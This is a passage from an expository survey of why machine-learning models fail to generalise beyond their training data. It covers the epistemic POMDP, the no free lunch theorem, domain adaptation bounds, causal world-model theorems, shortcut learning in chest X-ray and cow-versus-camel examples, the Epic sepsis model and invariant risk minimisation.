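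Wang and colleagues conjecture that this explains the passing trick. Just before the end of those games, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network, which has a similar design but had trained on such games, typically predicted the score to within about two points. So a network of this kind can evaluate the positions correctly, and KataGo lacked training on them.

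If this is right, anything that takes an agent off its usual path during training should help. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues sometimes replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one during training. This improved its results on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried. Rewarding the agent for a more random policy helped about as much. These results may also have to do with what the agent doesn't know about a new level.

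### Not knowing which environment it is in

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) explains this second reason with a guessing game. The agent sees an image and keeps guessing its label until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. With unlimited training images, the best policy is to give the correct label every time, which requires no memory. With a limited number of training images, standard methods still produce a policy without memory, which always gives the label that seems most likely.

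To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a new image shows a garment and that the training data support three possible labels, T-shirt with probability 0.6, coat with 0.3 and dress with 0.1. A round stops after 20 wrong guesses. An agent that says "T-shirt" every time has an expected score of

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8

An agent that works through the labels in order of probability, and never repeats a wrong one, has an expected score of

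0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5

Both agents make the same first guess and are right 60 per cent of the time, so an ordinary image classification test would give them the same score. But the first does sixteen times worse in the game. An agent with no memory could still improve by randomising its guesses. The best such policy guesses "T-shirt" a little under half the time and scores about −1.7. Training gives the agent no reason to learn either of the better policies, because it learns the labels of the training images, so its first guess in training is always right.

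Ghosh generalises this as follows. A limited set of training levels D is consistent with many environments M that differ on levels outside the set. Bayesian reasoning assigns each of them a probability, P(M given D). In a new level, the agent is in effect in one of these environments without knowing which. It may see the whole screen, but it can't see which rules connect the screen to the right move. A decision problem with hidden information of this sort is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh calls this one the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. A policy π generalises as well as possible exactly when it maximises

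J(π) = E[return of π in M], with M drawn from P(M given D)

Standard training maximises the return on the training levels, as if they removed all uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that needs no memory or randomness. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the best policy usually depends on what has happened so far, and it may include actions taken only to gain information. Ghosh describes agents in a new maze that walk into a wall, see that they have not moved, and walk into it again until time runs out. A policy that was perfect in the training mazes can therefore fail completely because of one wrong move.

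Nobody can calculate P(M given D) exactly for most interesting problems. Ghosh and his co-authors developed an approximate method, LEEP, which did better than a standard algorithm on new levels of four Procgen games. Ghosh calls it a crude approximation. The theory also fits the CoinRun result, since a more random policy is less likely to repeat the same mistake forever, but we can't tell from the experiment whether this or the wider range of states was responsible.

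### Agents that learn from recent experience

The better player of the guessing game changes its behaviour within a round without changing its parameters. Researchers working on in-context reinforcement learning try to give agents this ability in general. The agent is usually a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and its input includes the present state and a record of recent states, actions and rewards. An agent that has learned to use this record can adapt to a new task while its parameters stay fixed. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which a transformer trained only on Ant, a simulated walking robot, adapted to other control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

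He and colleagues wanted to explain when this should work. They studied a simulated robot arm in five families of tasks, including placing an object on a shelf, sliding a plate and pressing a button. Their transformer doesn't choose any actions. It estimates the value of a state, meaning the expected return from there, using a record of 1,000 steps. For a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the error in the current estimates V is

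b = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Each of the network's 30 layers corrects the estimates once, and an error at one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The researchers set the attention weights by hand so that the layers do exactly this calculation. Training adjusted little more than the size of the corrections.

Networks trained on one of four task families generally also reduced their errors on the other three, although those trained on picking up and placing an object began to diverge on plate-sliding late in training. On a fifth family, button-pressing, the errors of networks trained on the first four grew, and a network trained on button-pressing failed on those four. These results cover only the early part of each attempt, because the values later change too abruptly for the method.

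These results show that one set of weights can learn about several tasks from their data, but they are only modest evidence of transfer, since what carried over was mostly a suitable step size. The theory offers an explanation for the failure. The network measures the similarity of two states x and y as exp(x·y/δ), where δ is a fixed number that controls how sharply similarity varies between states. A δ of 10 suited the first four families, but button-pressing needed 2.5. He and colleagues leave finding a network that can set δ from its recent experience to future work, so for now they have to choose it for each kind of task.

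## What can theory guarantee beyond the training data?

The theory by He and colleagues covers one type of network and one simulated robot arm. Other theorists have asked what a learner of any design could achieve outside its training data. Some of their theorems look like proofs that machine learning can only work near its training data, so their assumptions matter.

### No free lunch

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, and each has the label 0 or 1. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the correct labels of A, B and C and has to predict the label of D.

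If a learner sees the labels 1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, two labellings of all four inputs fit, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1). They disagree about D, so any prediction for D is right under one and wrong under the other. The same is true for each of the eight ways to label A, B and C. Averaged over all 16 labellings, every learner is therefore right about D half the time. A learner that always gives the opposite of the best neural network's prediction for D does as well as the network.

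Wolpert published the general version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that, under this theorem, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs averages 50 per cent across all possible two-label problems. They also describe a version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which for every learner there is some task that it will very probably do badly on but that another learner gets completely right.

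Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible labellings with equal weight, and almost all labellings of a large set of e-mails have no pattern. The theorem applies to any unseen input, so if it showed that learned models cannot transfer, it would also show that a spam filter cannot recognise new spam from the distribution it trained on. Spam filters do work, so the theorem's average must be a poor description of the problems people actually have.

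Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A short program can print a million zeros, but among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Real labels are very different from typical random strings. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of their data sets, and for most data sets the compressed labels were well below the size random labels would need.

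Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged each row as an image, and found that a small network designed for images still predicted well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities the longer their shortest formula was. Even language models with random parameters gave higher probabilities to simple, repetitive sequences. A learner with this bias would predict 0 for D after seeing 0, 0 and 0. It will beat chance if simple labellings are more common in practice than in Wolpert's average.

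This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem against general-purpose learning. But the theorem still shows that success on unseen inputs depends on an assumption about which labellings are likely, and the training data cannot supply all of that assumption. A preference for simplicity also gives no reason to choose between two equally simple rules, such as the two that fit the cat and dog images with the red pixel. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from failures on out-of-distribution cases.

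### A bound on the error in a new domain

Theorists can say more if they assume something about how the old and new domains are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn in a source domain S and then have to work in a target domain T. Their best-known result limits the target error of any rule h in the family H of candidate rules:

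ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases that h gets wrong. The joint error λ is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single rule in H can reach, and h* is the rule that reaches it. The divergence d measures how much the domains differ in how often rules in H disagree with each other. Specifically, ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain.

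The proof takes three steps. In it, ε_T(h, h*) is the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree, and ε_S(h, h*) is the same share for source cases.

- If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
- By the definition of d, they cannot disagree much more often in the target than in the source, so ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d.
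- If they disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting these together gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

In an invented example, a model uses a blood reading x to predict whether a patient is ill. Each rule in H classes patients as ill if x is above a certain threshold, and the true threshold is 0.5. At the hospital that supplied the training data, readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model has learned a threshold of 0.52, so it misclassifies 2 per cent of patients there.

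At a second hospital, readings are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.2. Rules with thresholds of 0 and 0.2 disagree on 20 per cent of patients at the first hospital and none at the second. No other pair gives a larger gap, so ½d = 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors at either hospital, so λ = 0. The bound on the target error is 0.02 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.22. The actual error is still 0.02, so the bound is correct but very loose.

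Now suppose readings at the second hospital run from 1 to 2. The ranges don't overlap, so ½d rises to 1 and the bound becomes 1.02, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Yet the model gets every patient at the second hospital right, because they are all ill and all above its threshold. Suppose instead that patients are ill only above 1.5. Everyone at the first hospital is then healthy, any threshold from 1 upwards fits the training data perfectly, and the model may be wrong about up to half of the second hospital's patients. In both cases λ is 0 and ½d is 1, so a large divergence is compatible with both complete success and serious failure.

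A large λ is worse. Suppose both hospitals have readings from 0 to 1, but the second uses equipment whose scale runs backwards, so that low readings indicate illness. The inputs look identical, so d is 0, but every threshold that suits one hospital fails at the other, and λ is 1. Failure is certain this time because λ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors, so ε_T(h) is at least λ − ε_S(h), which is 0.98 for this model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that when λ is large, there is no hope of finding a good rule for the target by training only on the source.

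Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled samples of both domains, as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes. But calculating λ requires labels from the target, which developers often lack. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with the error that one domain's true labelling rule would make in the other, though that error also depends on the target's labels.

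### Making two domains look alike

The bound suggests improving transfer by reducing d. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes one method, in which developers train one network to tell the domains apart and another to turn the inputs into features that make this as hard as possible. But λ, the lowest possible joint error, also depends on the features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that λ was much higher with features from this kind of training than with features from an ordinary pretrained image network.

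*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem showing that some error is unavoidable when labels differ in frequency between domains but the model's features have the same distribution. In the earlier dengue example, 5 per cent of patients have the disease in normal times and 40 per cent in an outbreak. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both periods, the model must diagnose dengue in the same share of patients, q, in both. Its error is at least |q − 0.05| in normal times and at least |q − 0.40| in the outbreak, so the two errors add up to at least 0.35 whatever q is. This bound assumes perfectly aligned features, so a model that keeps the difference between the periods can avoid it.

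### Conditions for success in unseen domains

Vuong and colleagues also ask what a model trained on several domains needs in order to work in new ones, with no data from them. They assume that each input combines a causal factor, which determines the label, with an environmental factor, which doesn't. In a photograph of a dog, these might be the animal's shape and the background. They also assume that the training domains together contain every value of the causal factor. This excludes cases like the straight line fitted to a parabola, where x went beyond the training range.

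Under these assumptions, a model can be the best possible in every domain only if it is the best possible in each training domain and its internal features keep all the information about the causal factor. If an early layer discards the animal's shape, no later layer can recover it.

To make success certain, a model that is the best possible in every training domain needs one of three further things:

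- Its features depend on the causal factor alone.
- The training domains contain every combination of causal and environmental factors, such as each kind of animal on each background.
- The model remains the best possible after every change to the images that leaves the causal factor intact.

Developers cannot verify any of these with only a few training domains. They can encourage them during training, but a method that enforces them too strongly may discard information about the causal factor.

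Vuong and colleagues think this explains the disappointing record of methods designed for new domains. Across five collections of images, five such methods, including invariant risk minimisation, averaged between 61.6 and 62.6 per cent accuracy, while ordinary empirical risk minimisation averaged 63.3. In a separate test, they penalised a network for the amount of information its features carried. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy on sketches from 82.6 to 44.1 per cent but barely changed it on photographs.

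The sketch result fits the theory well. The evidence from the researchers' own method, which aligns features while trying to respect the necessary conditions, is weaker. It averaged 64.6 per cent. The researchers write that it beat the other methods on every collection, but in their results older methods did better on two of the five. SWAD, an existing technique that averages a network's parameters from different points in training, scored higher overall, at 66.9 per cent, and the best combination of methods reached 68.6.

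### Some split always defeats the learner

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The possible inputs form an infinite set, and the true rule belongs to a known family of rules. The learner receives the correct label for every input in a finite training region, and it succeeds only if it then outputs a rule that labels every possible input correctly.

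If a family of possible rules contains at least three rules, then for any number M there is provably a training region with M inputs on which no learner can succeed for every rule in the family. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 upwards and the possible rules are "yes to even numbers", "yes to every number" and "yes to multiples of 4". A learner is trained on the first million even numbers, all labelled "yes". These labels rule out the multiples of 4, but the other two rules fit equally well, so the learner will be wrong if it picks one and the other is true.

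In the general case, at least two of the three rules must agree on any given input, because there are only two labels. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so at least one pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training region consists of M of those inputs, the learner cannot tell that pair of rules apart.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one doesn't average over patternless labellings. Three simple rules are enough to prove it, so a preference for simplicity does not restore the guarantee. Allowing a small error doesn't help either. Yang and colleagues show that even if every input has some chance of appearing in the test, there is a level of error that the learner cannot be guaranteed to get below, however large M is.

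If the family is finite and every input has some chance of appearing in training, enough random samples make a low error very likely. But if the training distribution leaves some inputs out, a learner can still fail at least half the time for some true rule, even with unlimited samples.

The theorem refers only to "some" split, though, and someone had to choose a very unhelpful one for the example. Training on the numbers 1 and 2 would have identified the rule, since "even" gives no and yes, "every number" gives yes and yes, and "multiples of 4" gives no and no. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every split at once, but a guarantee for a particular split remains possible.

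### When the order of domains is fixed

Suppose the learner sees larger and larger regions in an order fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues prove that if the family of rules is finite, there is a point after which the labels always identify the true rule, whichever one it is.

If the family is infinite but its rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a weaker guarantee holds. The learner goes through the list and outputs the first rule that fits the labels so far. Every wrong rule before the true one will eventually fail to fit a label, so the learner will settle on the true one. This guarantee covers every rule that a computer program can apply, if we ignore how long the search would take. But the labels seen so far may never be enough to prove that the learner has reached the true rule. If the family contains "always no" and, for each number k, "yes only to k", then even after a million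 "no" labels, the next could be "yes".

Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs longer than those in training. Models trained on adding five-digit numbers often fail on six-digit numbers, according to Yang and colleagues. They also summarise results on how much training would be enough in principle. If a machine with at most q internal states can apply the rule while reading one symbol at a time, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 are enough. With ten states, that means strings of up to 18 symbols, and there are over half a million of those even if the only symbols are 0 and 1. For linear context-free grammars, a richer class of rules, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar.

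These results concern what the labels determine, but even when the labels determine the rule, an ordinary training method may not find it. The results also apply only to length. Yang and colleagues prove that ordering problems by something else, such as the difficulty of theorems or the depth of reasoning, can make the required training grow faster than any rate chosen beforehand. So even a proof that a model can handle longer sums would not show that it can handle harder problems.

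### What a robust agent must have learned

The theorems so far concern what a learner can work out from its data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with distribution shift. They conclude that it must have learned a causal model, which describes which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, and so predicts the effects of interventions.

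To see why, suppose half of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. Of those who have it, 80 per cent have a fever, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A patient without a fever then has a 20 per cent chance of having the disease. The doctor should order a scan if the chance is above 30 per cent, so she doesn't order one. The hospital now picks a share p of its patients at random and gives them a drug that removes any fever. She knows p, but not which patients have had the drug. If the disease causes the fever, a normal temperature has become less reassuring, and the chance that a patient without a fever has the disease is

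(0.1 + 0.4p) / (0.5 + 0.5p)

This chance passes 30 per cent when p passes 0.2, and she should then start ordering scans for these patients. If the fever caused the disease, removing it would protect them, and the chance would stay at 20 per cent whatever p was. The hospital's records from before the drug would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone which response is right.

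An outsider could learn what the doctor knows by watching her decisions. If she starts ordering scans just as p passes 0.2, her decisions reflect the correct direction of cause, and the switching point gives information about the probabilities. The proof uses many such switching points, from interventions on different variables, to reconstruct the whole causal model from the agent's decisions.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must do well after interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, including random mixtures of interventions. It must also know what has changed, as the doctor knows p. Coping with unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. The agent's decisions must not affect the outcome by changing the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not Breakout. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose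 actions change their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that, according to its title, makes this extension. The best decision must also depend on the environment. Even under these assumptions, the theorem has exceptions in a few finely balanced environments.

A causal model can still be reconstructed from an agent whose decisions fall slightly short of the best, but the model will be slightly wrong, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these interventions. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may need only part of the model.

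### New goals in the same environment

A similar theorem covers agents that act over many steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The goal may also allow alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other.

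Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n subgoals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on which goal the agent pursues when given two incompatible ones. For example, suppose the agent must bet on whether a door will open more than k times in 100 attempts. If the door has a 0.7 probability of opening on each attempt, a competent agent will switch from betting yes to betting no when k reaches about 70.

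For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the error when n is 51 may be nearly seven times P, so even a very capable agent may know little about such events. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's choices.

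They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, at least in a very small environment.

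The theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues show that handling changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge, because transition probabilities alone may not reveal which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. They also stress that finding a world model in an agent's policy doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

### A condition for transfer

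Both theorems show that an agent has learned a model of its environment if it succeeds widely enough. They don't show whether neural networks can learn such a model. Someone who believes they can't could use the theorems to argue that wide transfer is impossible, while someone who has seen a network transfer widely enough could argue from them that it has learned a model.

A proof that transfer is impossible in a given case must also show that the training data leave the model undetermined. The hospital records leave it undetermined because they fit both a model in which the disease causes the fever and one in which the fever causes the disease. But more data can change this, even without new diagnoses. For example, a rise in body temperatures across the hospital during a known outbreak of the disease would be evidence that the disease causes the fever. Richens and Everitt leave open whether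 current training methods are enough to learn causal world models.

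## Why do models learn cues that hold only where they were trained?

Of the many rules that fit its training data, a model often learns one that works only where the data came from.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but once the researchers varied the positions it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the objects by their position rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because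 the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the rule the researchers wanted.

In that example, shape and position predicted the label equally well. A shortcut can also predict it better than shape does. In an invented example, a model has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In training, the background (pasture or desert) matches the animal in 95 per cent of photographs. The shape the network can detect matches in only 90 per cent, because some animals are partly hidden. A model that uses only the background therefore scores 95 per cent, and one that uses only shape scores 90. In new photographs where 95 per cent of the cows are in deserts and 95 per cent of the camels are on pasture, the background model's score falls to 5 per cent, while the shape model still scores 90.

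Using both cues is no more accurate than using the background alone. The background gives odds of 19 to 1 and shape gives odds of 9 to 1, so if their errors are independent, the odds favour the background by about 2 to 1 when the cues disagree. The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore always follows the background, and more photographs of the same kind would only add evidence for that rule.

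D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call it a structural failure when a model learns cues that hold only where it was trained, because the rule developers want is not the one that scores best in training. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink gave the model information that might not be visible in the skin. A model that has to make the diagnosis before any doctor does will not have the ink.

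Removing a cue from the data does not always stop a model from using it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Taking out the applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

### Why training keeps the easy cue

Goldblum and colleagues attribute much of neural networks' success to their preference for simple patterns, but this preference can also lead them to learn shortcuts. According to Geirhos and colleagues, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, is biased towards simple functions. The most common loss for classification also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

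A calculation shows how a network can keep a cue it doesn't need. Suppose that shape is now a perfect guide and the background still matches in 95 per cent of photographs. Each cue is +1 if it indicates a cow and −1 if it indicates a camel, and the model computes

score = a × shape + b × background

A positive score means "cow". With the usual logistic loss, the average loss is

0.95 × log(1 + e^−(a + b)) + 0.05 × log(1 + e^−(a − b))

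A model with b = 0 and a large a would get every photograph right with almost no loss. But gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, and its first step raises b 90 per cent as much as a, because the background predicts the label nearly as well. b then settles at about 1.47, where 0.95e^−b = 0.05e^b and the photographs with matching backgrounds push it up as hard as the others push it down. The weight a keeps growing, but more and more slowly as the loss approaches zero. With a step size of 1, it is about 6 after 1,000 steps and about 11 after 100,000.

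After 1,000 steps this model correctly classifies every training and held-out photograph. But suppose a cow in a desert is mostly hidden behind a rock, so that its shape cue has only a fifth of the usual strength. Shape then contributes about 1.2 to the score and the background contributes −1.47, so the model classifies the cow as a camel.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives a theoretical explanation of why linear classifiers like this one rely on spurious cues even in tasks that should be easy. It finds that such cues skew the training data in two ways, one geometric and one statistical. The slow unlearning in the cow example is statistical, since it depends on how often the background and the label agree.

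### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data can determine only this difference.

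Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A disease with D = 2 and β = 0.7 fits, and so does one with D = 10 and β = 0.3. In the standard model, about 4.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and found that the forecast depended on the starting value they chose for D.

They then looked for the same problem in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. On ordinary test photographs their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was little or no help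 in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model pretrained on 300 million images was much more accurate on pixelated photographs, at 55.5 per cent, but accuracy also varied far more between its copies on these than on ordinary photographs.

Copies of medical models varied too. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease scored similarly on cameras that appeared in the training data, but their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from it. The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Its copies varied more on some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of that, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

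If two identically trained models perform differently on new data, the training data didn't make the worse one's failure inevitable. Choosing the better model need not reduce accuracy on the original problem, whereas in the first version of the cow example, ignoring the background lowers that accuracy by five percentage points.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a network that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays works at hospitals it wasn't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of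 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at the NIH. One trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. A network trained on data from both hospitals seemed to work much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two, but it scored only 0.815 in Indiana.

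The jointly trained network got its high score largely by telling the hospitals apart. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as the network trained there, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

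Zech and colleagues tested this explanation. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent while changing only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
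| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but their performance in Indiana did not improve. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain whether the shortcut made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, which leaves wide margins of error.

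Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Some shortcuts would go unnoticed in a test at another hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that relies on the tube could score well at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

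### The Epic sepsis model

Much simpler models have had similar problems. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression with "static coefficients", so every hospital received the same weights. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but outside tests from 2021 onwards found that it often performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

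Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason may have been the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so this cue can help a model predict a diagnosis without giving the doctors useful warning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But hospitals would still have needed different alarm settings. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At these settings, only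 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis.

All four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own patients before the study, so the results don't show how well it would work at a hospital that hadn't done so. Epic also changed the type of model, so local training may not explain all of the improvement. To the extent that it does, the developers solved the problem by training for each hospital rather than by finding a model that transfers. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

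### Does a better score at home mean a better score elsewhere?

Models that are more accurate on the training distribution are generally more accurate on shifted data too, even though they may get some of that accuracy from shortcuts. The most extensive early evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many models on their original test data and on shifted data, including new versions of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, but was weaker in some cases, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Accuracy can still change after a shift, though the ranking of models largely stays the same.

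Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this average can hide serious failures. In the cow example, suppose the background matches the animal in 92 per cent of photographs from a new country. The model that uses the background scores 92 per cent there and the model that uses shape scores 90, so the model that did better where they were trained still does better on average. But on the 8 per cent of photographs with a misleading background, the background model gets everything wrong, while the shape model still gets 90 per cent right.

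To look for such subsets in real data, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set. They then used an algorithm to search the new data for the examples on which the models' accuracy was most negatively correlated with their accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on. For chest X-rays, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all the new data and −0.60 on a subset containing about three quarters of it. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest. In a data set of object sketches, the largest such subset was only 6 per cent of the data.

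*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT professor whose group did the work, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, models that did better where they were trained tended to do somewhat worse on those examples, which is a much weaker result than the best model becoming the worst.

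The researchers tested each subset on models that had played no part in choosing it, because an algorithm that picks subsets to produce this result might find some in any data. The effect was weaker but still present when those models also had a different type of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the chosen subsets were not just the hardest cases.

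Miller and colleagues' finding is about averages, so the study does not contradict it. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy in a new setting can reasonably start with the model that is most accurate in the original setting, but that model may be a poor choice for a particular group of patients. The study's evidence comes from classifiers trained for each task. Models trained on both images and text, which the researchers used without further training, kept a positive correlation on every subset. This may not show that they are robust, as they may have been trained on these public data sets.

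### Invariant risk minimisation

If a shortcut works better in some places than in others, developers could use the difference to detect it. This is the idea behind invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019. Developers keep their training data in separate collections, called environments, such as one for each hospital. The model has two parts, Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for the Φ and w that

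minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over all environments e,

provided that w is the best possible choice for Φ in every environment separately

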